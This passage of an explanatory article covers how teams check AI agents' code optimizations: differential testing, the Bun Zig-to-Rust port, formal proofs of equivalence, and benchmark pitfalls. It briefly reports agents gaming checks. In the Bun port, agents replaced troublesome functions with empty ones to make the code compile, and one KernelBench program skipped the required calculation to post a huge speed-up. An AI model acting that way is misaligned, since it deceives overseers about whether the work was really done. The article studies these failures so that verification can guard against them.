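The optimization loop weakens the evidence further. It discards every change that fails a test, so a batch will pass those tests whether or not it contains faults that they miss. Replayed requests have the same weakness if the loop uses them to choose changes, and an agent that can read the expected answers may even memorize them. To use the rule of three, the tester must run the final version on a *held-out workload*, a set of inputs the loop has never had access to. If that run reveals a mismatch and the agent repairs the code, the tester needs a new sample to get a new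 bound.

### When it is hard to define "the same"

Some correct optimizations change the output slightly. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of addition matters. In the usual number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. An optimization that divides a long sum among several processors changes the order of addition. Testers therefore allow small differences, but this can hide a real fault. A tiny difference can also have a large effect if the program compares the number with a limit, so testers should also compare the decisions that the old and new versions make.

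Concurrency means that parts of a program run at the same time. If two parts use the same data, the result may depend on which part reaches it first, and a fault may appear only once in ten thousand runs of the same input, so comparing the two versions once per input is weak evidence that they behave the same. Testers can repeat each input under heavy load or force the parts to run in different orders. They can also use a tool that reports unprotected access to shared data even when the output is correct.

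Two versions can return all the same answers and still differ in timing. A shortcut may make common templates faster but a rare one so slow that the browser times out. Testers should record the slowest response times as well as the average.

Memory growth takes a long time to show. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) measured this fault in the software tool Bun by building the same project repeatedly in one process. The old version leaked about 3 MB per build and was using 6,745 MB after 2,000 builds, while the new version levelled off at about 609 MB. Both versions would have passed a test that ran only one build. The danger is greater for optimized code that stores results for reuse, because the store keeps growing if nothing empties it.

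Security depends on inputs that ordinary users don't send. An optimization might remove a length check that no normal request needs, and replayed traffic would show no difference. An optimization might also leave every answer unchanged and still reveal a secret. If it makes a password check stop at the first wrong character, an attacker can learn from the response time how many characters were right. Fuzzing helps detect the missing length check, but the password leak needs a separate timing test.

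If a template contains two mistakes, a faster parser may report a different one first than the old parser did. This is harmless to a person reading the error message but can break a program that searches the message for a particular phrase. The team has to decide whether the new error messages must match the old text exactly or only report the same kind of error.

Users also come to depend on undocumented behaviour, such as the order of items in a list. This is likely with Liquid because it tolerates malformed templates, and a merchant who makes a mistake but sees a correct page has no reason to fix it. Unit tests seldom cover such behaviour. Differential testing can detect changes to it if some input triggers them, but a person then has to decide which old behaviour the new version must preserve.

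### The Bun port

In May 2026, Bun's developers relied on an existing test suite for a far larger change than the Liquid batch. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's accepts. The main source is Sumner's account, published in July. He has an interest in the translation's success because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and whose AI model did the work.

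The agents were translating the code, not trying to make it faster, although the result was 2% to 5% faster on Sumner's benchmarks. But the reviewers had a similar problem, because more than a million added lines had to behave like the old code and nobody could read all of them.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests could be used on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests that made about 1.39 million checks. In the first automated run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, when every test passed on all six platforms.

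Besides the tests, at least two AI reviewers, separate from the agent that wrote the code, checked each piece for errors. They saw only the diff, not the agent's reasoning. They caught one fault, in code that compiled and looked plausible, where the program freed memory that a library was still using. Sumner also read much of the new code beside the old. While watching the process, he noticed that agents told to make the code compile were replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, so he changed their instructions.

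By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which Sumner says the team had fixed. He explains four of them.

| What went wrong | Why the versions differed | What a test would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Live page updates failed in some projects | A necessary step sat inside a debugging check, which Rust removes from release builds | The release build, since debug builds worked |
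| Reading certain text crashed the program | The old code ignored a leftover byte, and the new code stopped | UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes |
| Large projects hit a limit on stored file names | A temporary value cut the limit from 8.4 million to 270,272 | A very large project |
| The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | The new code processed colour markers after inserting the name, not before | A package name printed as a link |

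Differential fuzzing might well have found the odd byte, and replaying the builds of large real projects might have found the file limit. The limit also exposed an error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The old version could write past the end of a list, while the Rust version stopped the program at that point.

Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* relays a complaint from unnamed critics that someone altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements can be true. One existing test required Bun to report an error when it read 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read them successfully. Such a test can pass only if someone changes the test or the program. Changing the test could be reasonable, but a person should read every altered test, because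 an altered test can hide a fault in any amount of code.

After the merge, the team added continuous fuzzing of every parser in Bun. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a third-party changelog, reports that developers also patched 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge. A week later they fixed a rare crash under heavy concurrency, according to *Security hardening and crash fixes land* (2026). Some of these faults may have been older than the port.

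The new version reached many users before its stable release. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used it since 17 June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed, apart from a faster start. Willison (2026) confirmed part of this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer. The cloud company Prisma tested the port under conditions where it had seen the old version fail, and found that the port behaved better. Prisma also warned that the translated code still needed human review.

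The stable release, version 1.4, came on 20 August, more than three months after every test had passed. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists release dates that Sumner announced and missed, and reports more than 5,000 open pull requests. According to the release notes (Bun, 2026), Bun now runs 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program it is meant to replace. These tests give the team a second source of expected results, one that does not inherit the Zig version's mistakes.

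Version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, according to Bun, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 fixes on 10 October. These totals can include old bugs and faults in new features, so they don't show how many porting errors users found after the release. The 19 regressions are a minimum. A suite with about 60 times as many tests as Liquid's missed them, as did the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading. The same suite was still good enough to guide the agents to a usable version.

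### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

A maintainer may refuse code even if it is correct. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automated test results with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They decided whether they would merge it and gave a reason if they wouldn't.

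Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided the AI acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

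The reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the original problem. The tests had missed the last two kinds of fault, and the tasks were small, with the original human fix changing about 17 lines on average. The opposite error was rare. Among patches that had failed the tests, maintainers found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human author can usually respond to comments and try again. The maintainers could not run their usual automated checks, and newer models might do better.

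When testers check an optimization, they can run the old and new versions of the whole program and compare the results, because the old version is right about nearly everything. This finds much of the damage to other code, but not poor code quality. For a bug fix, the old version gives the wrong answer in the case being fixed, so testers can't use it to check that case.

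## Proving that the new code does the same as the old

A proof can cover every input, not just the ones somebody tests. An optimizing compiler translates a program and rearranges its work so that it runs faster. Compilers are the oldest case of people trusting optimized code that almost nobody reads.

### Why programmers trust compilers

A compiler optimizes by applying fixed rules, such as replacing the multiplication of a whole number by 2 with an addition. Its developers write each rule once, with the conditions under which it holds, and the compiler applies it to every program it translates. A faulty rule damages many programs, so somebody is likely to notice, and one repair fixes them all. Developers have been making such repairs to GCC and LLVM, the two best-known open-source compilers, for decades. The programming language's definition specifies what each construct means, so developers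 can decide whether the program or the compiler is at fault.

An agent's edit has few of these advantages. It changes one place in one program, so it has no record of earlier use, and only that program's users can discover that it is wrong. For many malformed Liquid templates, the old code's output is the only definition of the right output. The model behind the agent may have a good record, but that record comes from other edits, whereas a compiler applies the same rule each time.

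Even compilers have been trusted somewhat more than they deserved. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, a form of differential testing. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, meaning that the bugs block a release.

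Of the GCC and LLVM bugs, 23 appeared even with the optimizer turned off. The bugs are evidence that compilers can still have serious faults in handling rarely used combinations of language features, even after decades of use and testing with large test suites. Because Csmith's programs combine features in unusual ways, the bug counts don't measure how often compilers damage ordinary programs.

### Proving the optimizer once

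Xavier Leroy's C compiler, CompCert, comes with a *machine-checked proof* that its translation preserves the behaviour of any program it accepts, so nobody has to check the output for each new program. "Machine-checked" means that the proof is written in a formal language and a separate program verifies every step.

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert and found that it sometimes produced wrong code. Six of the bugs were in the front end, the part that first reads the source, which the proof did not cover at the time. In one case, CompCert compared −1 with a number that was either 0 or 1 and got the wrong answer. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. It left out the 16-bit limit on one field, so the compiler could put −44,432 in a field whose minimum is −32,768. The next tool in the chain rejected the resulting code.

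Csmith found bugs in the optimizing part of every compiler tested except CompCert. After Leroy had extended the proof to more of the front end, Yang and colleagues tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no case where it generated wrong code. This result covers only part of C, because Csmith generated no floating-point numbers or strings, but it is still strong evidence for the value of proof. The same method found bugs in every other compiler, and within hours in the commercial ones.

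Few people have followed Leroy's example. In *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, the compiler researchers Lopes and Regehr consider existing production compilers too difficult to prove correct, which leaves the choice of writing a new compiler designed for proof or accepting a weaker check. Language models may reduce the work of writing proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the agent Claude Code developed the correctness proof for one stage of CertiCoq, another verified compiler, while the researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the proofs.

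A verified optimizer can apply only rules that somebody has proved correct. It would never replace Liquid's scanner with a new routine, because no general rule describes that change.

### Proving each result separately

In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed *translation validation*, in which a checker proves that each output of a compiler matches its input, so the compiler itself need not be proved correct. Necula applied the idea to an optimizing compiler in 2000. This suits an agent's edits much better, because the checker needs only the code before and after. The agent need not be reliable, provided the checker never accepts a wrong proof.

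Alive2 compares an LLVM function before and after optimization, and either proves the change valid or returns inputs on which the optimized version is wrong. It relies on an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions or shows that none exist. Alive2 found 47 new bugs when run on LLVM's own unit tests.

Take the rule that replaces `x * 2` with `x + x`. To keep the numbers small, suppose that integers have 8 bits and run from −128 to 127. The solver receives one question:

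```
Is there an x for which x * 2 and x + x give different results?
```

If x is 100, the result, 200, doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit integer. Most processors handle this *overflow* by subtracting 256, which gives −56. The addition also overflows to −56. The two expressions agree for all 256 values of x, so the solver finds no counterexample, which proves that they are equivalent. A computer could test all 256 values, but two 64-bit inputs have about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, too many to test, so the solver reasons about the bits symbolically.

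The next rewrite finds the midpoint between two positions in a list, where 0 ≤ x ≤ y.

```
                 Old: (x + y) / 2            New: x + (y - x) / 2

x = 20,  y = 50  70 / 2 = 35                 20 + 30 / 2 = 35
x = 100, y = 120 220 becomes -36, then -18   100 + 20 / 2 = 110
```

In a language that defines overflow this way, the second row is a counterexample and the solver rejects the rewrite, although 110 is the answer the programmer presumably wanted. C, however, leaves overflow in its ordinary signed integers undefined. The old code then has no defined result for 100 and 120, and the new code may return anything. The question for the solver becomes:

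```
Are there an x and a y, with 0 <= x <= y, for which
  the old code has a defined result, and
  the new code has a different result or none?
```

No such pair exists, so the rewrite is valid in C. The relation is called *refinement*. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr explain that they use it instead of equivalence because compilers often change a program's meaning in ways the language allows.

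The condition 0 ≤ x ≤ y is essential. With x = −100 and y = 100, the old code gives 0, while the new code overflows because it has to compute 200. Whether the rewrite is correct also depends on the language. In Ruby, integers grow as needed and division rounds down, so it is correct for all whole numbers.

A refinement proof also gives no protection where the old code's behavior was undefined. Yang and colleagues describe a routine tidy-up of C code that introduced an undefined operation, which led the compiler to remove a security check. The removal would still count as a valid refinement, because the mistake was already in the code the compiler received.

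### Combining a search with a proof

STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken published in 2013, searches for faster sequences of machine instructions. It judges candidates with tests during the search, because tests run quickly, and checks the result formally afterward. An optimization loop could likewise use tests to eliminate most attempts within seconds and run the prover only on those that pass.

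This arrangement also deals with interactions between changes. If each kept version is equivalent to the previous one, the last is equivalent to the first. In the shopping-cart example, the proof for the second change would fail because it would have to account for the shared "7" that the first change had introduced. If a maintainer removes one commit from the batch, however, the existing proofs no longer cover the result, and it needs a new one.

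An automatic solver can't always decide whether an agent's new code does the same as the old. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites LLM-Vectorizer, in which a language model rewrites loops and Alive2 checks them. Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of LLM-Vectorizer's test programs, but the others weren't necessarily wrong. Another system, which combined a solver with a language model as judge, had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

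### Models that write both the code and the proof

Ye and colleagues instead have the agent write the proof in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. A small part of Lean, called the *kernel*, checks every step, so whether the proof is accepted doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's explanation sounds. The old function serves as the specification, and the agent must prove that the new function returns the same result for every permitted input.

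In one task, the old function found the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be made by deleting items from a list. It tried both taking and skipping each number, which can mean 2ⁿ combinations for n numbers. The agent rewrote it to fill in a table of partial answers, which takes about n² steps, and the new version ran more than 4,000 times faster on the test workload. The agent also proved that every table entry the new code looks up equals what the old function would have computed for the same part of the list. A reviewer would have needed the same fact to trace the change.

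With GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, the agent wrote faster versions of 156 of 189 small functions (83%) and proved that they did the same as the originals. The median speed-up across all 189 was 12%, though a few very large gains made the average higher. Ye and colleagues then translated real C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and optimized 17 of them. The agent proved 92 rewrites equivalent to the original code. These rewrites made the functions 1.86 times as fast on average, but whole-program tasks only 1.12 times as fast.

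This is less useful for existing software than it sounds. Even after optimization, the Lean programs took nearly seven times as long as the originals on average, and were faster on only 3 of 51 tasks. The proofs also show only that the fast Lean code does the same as the slow Lean code. Only tests check the translation into Lean from the program that people use. Across the 40 programs that Ye and colleagues translated, the Lean versions passed 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed.

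*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to production code. It presents Trivet, a system that examines changes LLVM makes to short integer functions. One branch tries to prove a change valid while another looks for a counterexample, and Lean checks the resulting proof or counterexample. Trivet decided 147 of 148 cases. Proofs for changes without loops took 11 minutes on average, and counterexamples took about one minute.

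Alive2 proved 15 of the 30 valid fixed-size cases without loops in under a second each. It proved 5 of the other 15 with a two-hour limit, while Trivet proved all 15. Liao and colleagues had chosen those 15 because Alive2 couldn't finish them within its usual ten seconds, so the result doesn't show that Trivet is better in general. A team could reasonably try Alive2 first and use Trivet for the cases that remain unproved.

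In *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026), a person supplies a specification instead of an old program to match, and a model writes code and proofs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks them. Two models each completed three programs and then made one attempt to speed them up.

| Program | Lines of specification | Claude Fable 5.1: code, proof, run time | GPT-6 Astra: code, proof, run time |
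|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver, hard puzzles | 70 | 448 lines, 1,274 lines, 0.13 s | 197 lines, 468 lines, 47.8 s |
| Text compressor, 4 MB | 81 | 545 lines, 2,585 lines, 0.63 s | 210 lines, 356 lines, 25.6 s |
| Interpreter, a billion steps | 166 | 1,440 lines, 2,564 lines, 18.5 s | 359 lines, 514 lines, 189 s |

Both sets of programs satisfy the same specifications, yet one Sudoku solver is nearly 370 times as fast as the other. A proof of correct output does not establish how fast a program runs, so a team still has to measure speed. The faster programs cost about $1,026 at list prices and took about 21 hours to produce, compared with $47 and 33 minutes for the slower ones. The largest proof was for Djinnlang's own compiler, for which GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof.

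These research projects worked on code that the researchers chose or wrote for the purpose. Yao (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still expensive enough to be rare in production. None of the three systems supports Ruby, so Shopify couldn't apply them directly to Liquid. Some proofs don't need such a system, though. Liquid's table of stored integers has exactly 1,000 entries, so comparing each one with the old conversion's output proves that the table is right.

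### Where proofs are hard to obtain

No checker can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For example, suppose a function runs some other program and then returns 1. A shorter function that returns 1 immediately is equivalent only if the other program always finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs. Many pairs are easy to decide, but any sound checker will fail to give an answer for some. The team then has to discard the change, ask the agent for a version whose equivalence is easier to prove, or rely on tests.

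Loops cause much of the trouble in practice. Alive2 checks a loop only up to a fixed number of rounds, and Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) also limit the time and memory for each check. If the limit is eight rounds and a fault appears in the ninth, Alive2 misses it. A proof that covers any number of rounds needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. The following example, simplified from one by Liao and colleagues, divides 17 by 5 through repeated subtraction.

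```
                  x   count   count + (x / 5, rounded down)
Start            17     0     0 + 3 = 3
After 1 round    12     1     1 + 2 = 3
After 2 rounds    7     2     2 + 1 = 3
After 3 rounds    2     3     3 + 0 = 3
```

The value in the last column never changes. Once x is below 5, the second part of that value is zero, so the count must be the answer and a single division can replace the loop. The proof needs this invariant, and in Trivet the language model supplies it. Trivet did this for all 14 valid changes involving loops, though only for loops that have one simple body and that the change removes entirely.

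Trivet's single failure also involved a loop. The old code added x to a total n times, and the new code multiplied x by n. This change is wrong when n is zero and x is what LLVM calls "poison", the result of an earlier calculation with no defined value. The old loop then never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication uses it and returns poison. Trivet didn't find this counterexample, but it didn't accept the change either.

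Memory makes equivalence hard to prove because two names can refer to the same data. A change that is safe when the names refer to separate lists may be wrong when they refer to the same list. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that without further information, a verifier has to consider that any operation might touch any object in memory. If the code uses several threads, the verifier must also consider the orders in which they could run. Neither Trivet nor Djinnlang handles concurrency, and Ye and colleagues also exclude functions that read files or use the network.

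For floating-point numbers, a team can ask for a proof that the old and new results differ by less than some tolerance, instead of a proof that they are equal. But if each version is only proved to be within tolerance of the one before it, the latest version may still fall outside the tolerance of the original, because the permitted differences can accumulate.

A proof that covers only some inputs can be enough. If an agent can prove its fast parser correct only for tag names made of letters and digits, the program can check each name and use the old parser for any other. Ye and colleagues show that this combination is equivalent to the old code for every input and adds one check per call. This approach would fit Liquid well, since malformed templates are the hardest to reason about and probably uncommon.

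### Reading the specification instead of the code

If a proof has been checked, nobody needs to read the new code for errors in its output, but somebody has to read the theorem it proves. For an optimization, the theorem can be one line: the new function equals the old one for every input. The reader should look for conditions that limit it. A theorem that covered only well-formed templates would be true, but a batch could still break thousands of pages whose malformed templates happen to work today.

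The reviewer also needs to know that the agent couldn't get around the proof check. Ye and colleagues copy the agent's work into a fresh version of the project where the old code is unchanged. They reject any proof with unfinished steps or new assumptions, and any code that would run something other than the function in the proof. A program can do all of this, but a person should check once that it does.

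Using the old program as the specification avoids having to write one, but it preserves the old program's bugs. New behaviour still needs a written specification, which can be incomplete. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification does not also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

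Djinnlang guards against this kind of omission by requiring a proof that only one output is possible for each input. The sorting specification would fail this check because many different lists are in order. While drafting the specification for their compiler, Henniger and colleagues found four real mistakes in it through proofs that could not succeed. Requiring a single output can't detect a specification that is precise but wrong, such as one that calls for descending order when the user wanted ascending.

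Models can write specifications too. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid ones for 98.8% of the problems in a Lean benchmark. On the problems where the benchmark's own specifications were correct, its stricter scoring accepted 81.3% of Claude Code's. Someone still has to decide whether such a specification describes what users need, which the proof checker can't do. Metz adds in the New York Times article *Cyber Defence* that even verified applications may behave unexpectedly, because designers can't anticipate everything that happens in real use.

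Finally, the proof depends on the tools around it. The Lean kernel is software and has had bugs, though Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that it has versions in several programming languages, which are unlikely to all share the same fault. The compiler that turns proved code into machine instructions has usually not been proved correct, but unlike the agent's edit, it has many other users who would notice its faults.

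## Benchmarks and whether the measured gain is real

Tests and proofs of correct output don't measure speed, so the evidence for a speedup is a benchmark score. The optimization loop has already used that score to choose which changes to keep, so some of the reported gain may be luck. The benchmark may also differ from real use, or compare the new code with an unfairly slow version of the old. And the agent may have raised the score without doing the work that the score was supposed to measure.

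### Noise and lucky scores

A program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. Other programs compete for the processor, the processor slows down when it gets hot, and the data it needs may or may not still be in its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Suppose this noise gives a useless change a 5% chance of looking faster. If an agent tries 120 useless changes and keeps those that look faster, it will keep about six, and the chance that it keeps none is 0.2%. Somebody then has to maintain the extra code for no benefit.

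If a loop keeps any change that beats the best score so far, each lucky score it accepts becomes the score that later changes have to beat.

```
Chance that a useless change sets a new best score
  1st attempt      1/2      it has to beat only the original
  2nd attempt      1/3      it has to beat two earlier scores
  ...
  120th attempt    1/121    it has to beat 120 earlier scores

Expected number kept = 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/121 ≈ 4.4
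```

If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1%, the best of them will be about 2.6% better than the program's true speed, so the log will show a 2.6% gain for code that is no faster. A later change that really saves 1% will usually fail to beat that lucky score, and the loop will discard it.

Engineers can remove much of the noise before they do any statistics. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA times programs that agents write for its graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA fixes the processor's clock speed, runs one program at a time on each GPU, and clears the cache before every timed run. Each program gets 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs in each of three trials. Clearing the cache makes the runs comparable, though in real use the cache may already hold some of the data.

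Some quantities hardly vary between runs. Liquid makes almost the same number of allocations each time it renders the same page, so a 61% drop in allocations can't be luck, whereas a 1% drop in time easily could be. But the team still has to measure time, because users care how long the page takes.

The order of the runs also affects the result. Suppose two identical versions each run 20 times on a machine that gradually warms up, so that the fortieth run takes 2% longer than the first. If all the old version's runs come first, the new version looks about 1% slower. Alternating the two versions, which is called interleaving, shrinks the difference to about 0.05%. It also reduces the effect of any other slow change in the machine.

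Pairs of interleaved runs also show how uncertain the result is. Suppose the old version takes about 100 ms, the new one saves an average of 1 ms over 20 pairs, and the savings have a standard deviation of 2 ms.

```
Standard error            2 / √20           ≈ 0.45 ms
95% confidence interval   1 ± 2.09 × 0.45   = 0.06 to 1.94 ms
```

The 2.09 comes from a standard statistical table for 20 measurements. If a tester repeated this experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true saving. The interval here excludes zero, but the true saving could be almost nothing or nearly twice the measured one. The tester needs four times as many runs to halve the interval's width.

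An interval for one change doesn't account for the other 119. If the team keeps every change whose entire interval shows a speedup, each useless change still has a 2.5% chance of passing, so about three in every 120 useless changes will pass. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of error by the number of attempts. To hold the chance of keeping any useless change to 5%, the team sets a threshold that a useless change would pass only 0.04% of the time (5% ÷ 120). The measured saving then has to be about 3.3 times its standard error, compared with 1.6 times for a single change tested at 5%. Detecting a gain of the same size therefore takes roughly four times as many runs.

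This may be stricter than the team needs. Suppose 20 of the 120 changes are real improvements and all of them pass. A 5% standard also admits five of the other 100, so a fifth of the 25 accepted changes are useless. Methods that control the *false discovery rate* limit this share instead of trying to exclude every useless change. A team can also use a quick, loose test during the search, then remeasure each accepted change with many more runs and remove those that don't help. It then has to rerun the correctness tests on the reduced batch.

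A real improvement tends to look larger than it is when it was picked for its high score, because selecting by score also favours lucky changes. The remedy is to finish the search, run the final version against the original again, and report only the new measurement. *SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports one figure with this protection and one without. The researchers used agents to look for ways to make a coding agent cheaper to run, and found four. For the protected figure, they fixed a version with all four before testing it on the 51 tasks of the EdgeBench benchmark. With the model used in the search, this version scored 42.0 on average, against 44.8 for the original, and cost a third less.

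Their other version uses whichever of the four changes scored highest in those same tests, and it raised the average to 47.2. With a second model, a different change scored highest. The two models may benefit from different changes, but luck could produce the same pattern. Only a new test of the two winning changes could distinguish between these explanations.

Repeating the whole search shows whether the gain depends on one lucky run. Woo (2026), in *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent*, had agents speed up six routines in ASE, a widely used library for simulating atoms. Three independent runs made the routines 23.9, 24.1 and 21.8 times as fast on average, not counting parts that the agents had rewritten in C, a faster language. Although the average gain was repeatable, the runs produced different code, and the gain for a single routine differed by a factor of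 up to 2.3 between runs. What a team learns by studying the code from one run may therefore not apply to the next.

### What the benchmark measures

Suppose a request to an online shop takes 100 ms, including 20 ms in the template engine. If a new version cuts the engine's time by 53%, the reduction measured in Liquid's benchmark, the whole request takes 10.6% less time.

```
                     Before     After
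Template engine      20 ms      20 × (1 − 0.53) = 9.4 ms
Everything else      80 ms      80 ms
Whole request       100 ms      89.4 ms

Share saved = 0.20 × 0.53 = 0.106
```

Under Amdahl's law, even an engine that took no time would save only 20%. The real saving could be smaller. If the server keeps parsed templates in memory, faster parsing helps only the first request for each template. If the page has to wait for a database while the engine works, faster rendering may save nothing. Ye and colleagues' proved rewrites likewise sped up whole programs much less than single functions.

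A benchmark also needs the right mixture of work. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, built one from records of what Alibaba's servers do when they run AI models. (A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU.) The records came from groups of machines with more than 10,000 processors. The benchmark has 30 operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, with 440 combinations of input sizes. Yang and colleagues weighted each operation by its share of GPU time. Five operations take about 64% of the time that the 30 take together, and one of them, a form of attention, takes 36%. (Attention is the step in which a language model relates each word to the others.)

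A plain average over the 440 cases would weight the operations very differently. One minor operation accounts for 56 of the cases (13%) but only 2.5% of the time. The main attention operation has 25 cases (6%). An agent could raise the plain average by improving the minor operation, with almost no effect on Alibaba's servers.

Yang and colleagues scored each program against the hardware's limit. A processor can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, and whichever takes longer sets the minimum time. If an operation needs 10 ms of calculation and 40 ms of data movement, no program can finish it in less than 40 ms, and one that takes 400 ms scores 0.1. The table shows the results for the best two of six agents.

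| Measure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 92.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the hardware limit, median operation | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| Share of the hardware limit, weighted by GPU time | 0.059 | 0.107 |
| Speed relative to PyTorch's compiler, median operation | 2.29 | 3.06 |
| Speed relative to Alibaba's own code, median operation | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Weighting the results by GPU time turned GPT-5.5's small lead into a large one, because Claude Opus 4.7 did badly on the operations that took the most time. The last two rows show how much the results depend on the baseline. Both agents' code ran two to three times as fast as code from the compiler in PyTorch, a widely used library for AI programs. On the median operation, neither agent matched the code that Alibaba uses, and the other four agents reached at most a third of its speed.

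The agents might do better in other languages or on other processors, because they had to write in a language that was rare in the models' training data, and most of the tests ran on one type of processor. Yang and colleagues also later closed the gap by building their own optimization agent with a library of expert notes. Its code outperformed Alibaba's on both attention operations in their case study.

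The fair baseline is whatever the team would otherwise run. In KernelBench, a popular set of 250 tasks, a model must write GPU code that is faster than the equivalent PyTorch program. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that the PyTorch baseline left off a setting that recent NVIDIA GPUs support. Turning it on takes one line of code and makes large matrix multiplications much faster, with little loss of accuracy. They turned it on and added hidden tests with inputs that were larger, smaller or of the opposite sign.

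With both corrections, the best model's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, making its code slower on average than the code it was meant to replace. The new baseline alone changed the result of 21.2% of the tasks, and the hidden tests alone changed 11.6%. On tasks that chain several operations, the new baseline caused nearly all of the drop, lowering the best model's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations, where one program that skipped the required calculation on the original test inputs had recorded a 374-fold speed-up. In a set of 100 results, one such entry raises the geometric mean (the usual average for speed ratios) by about 6%.

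Zhang and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task, with no feedback, and counted the fastest correct one. The scores therefore still include some luck, but an agent that could measure and revise its code would probably have done better. Even after the corrections, the best model's code beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. When they switched to a number format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, that model's code ran the chained operations 1.63 times as fast as the baseline. However, 28% of its programs had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. A benchmark that measures only time would not show this, and a busy server might run out of memory.

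### Inputs unlike those in the search

A gain can disappear on a kind of input that the search never included. In *Optimizing the Optimizer*, Tsypin, Deshchenya and colleagues (2026) had agents improve Sella, a program that finds a stable shape for a molecule by repeatedly calculating the forces on its atoms and moving them. The force calculations take most of the time, so each version was scored by how many it needed. A change was kept only if it reduced this number on 469 training structures, and then on 465 validation structures, without producing less stable shapes. The table shows how many force calculations the two resulting programs needed on four other sets, as a percentage of Sella's.

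| Held-out set | Structures | Claude Fable 5.1's program | GPT-6 Astra's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like molecules | 500 | 73% | 81% |
| Pairs of linked amino acids | 673 | 65% | 78% |
| Amino acids beside other molecules | 475 | 70% | 93% |
| Drug-like molecules in water | 100 | 40% | 119% |

GPT-6 Astra's program had passed every check during the search, yet on molecules in water it needed about a fifth more calculations than the original. These problems are much harder, with Sella needing about 209 calculations for each, compared with 38 for the other sets. An average over all 1,748 structures would be about 85% and would hide the loss, so a team should report the gain separately for each kind of input. For a template engine, these might be the largest shops, the pages with the longest product lists, and the malformed templates. The comparison used one run per model, so it doesn't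 show that one model is better at this work.

### Higher scores without the intended work

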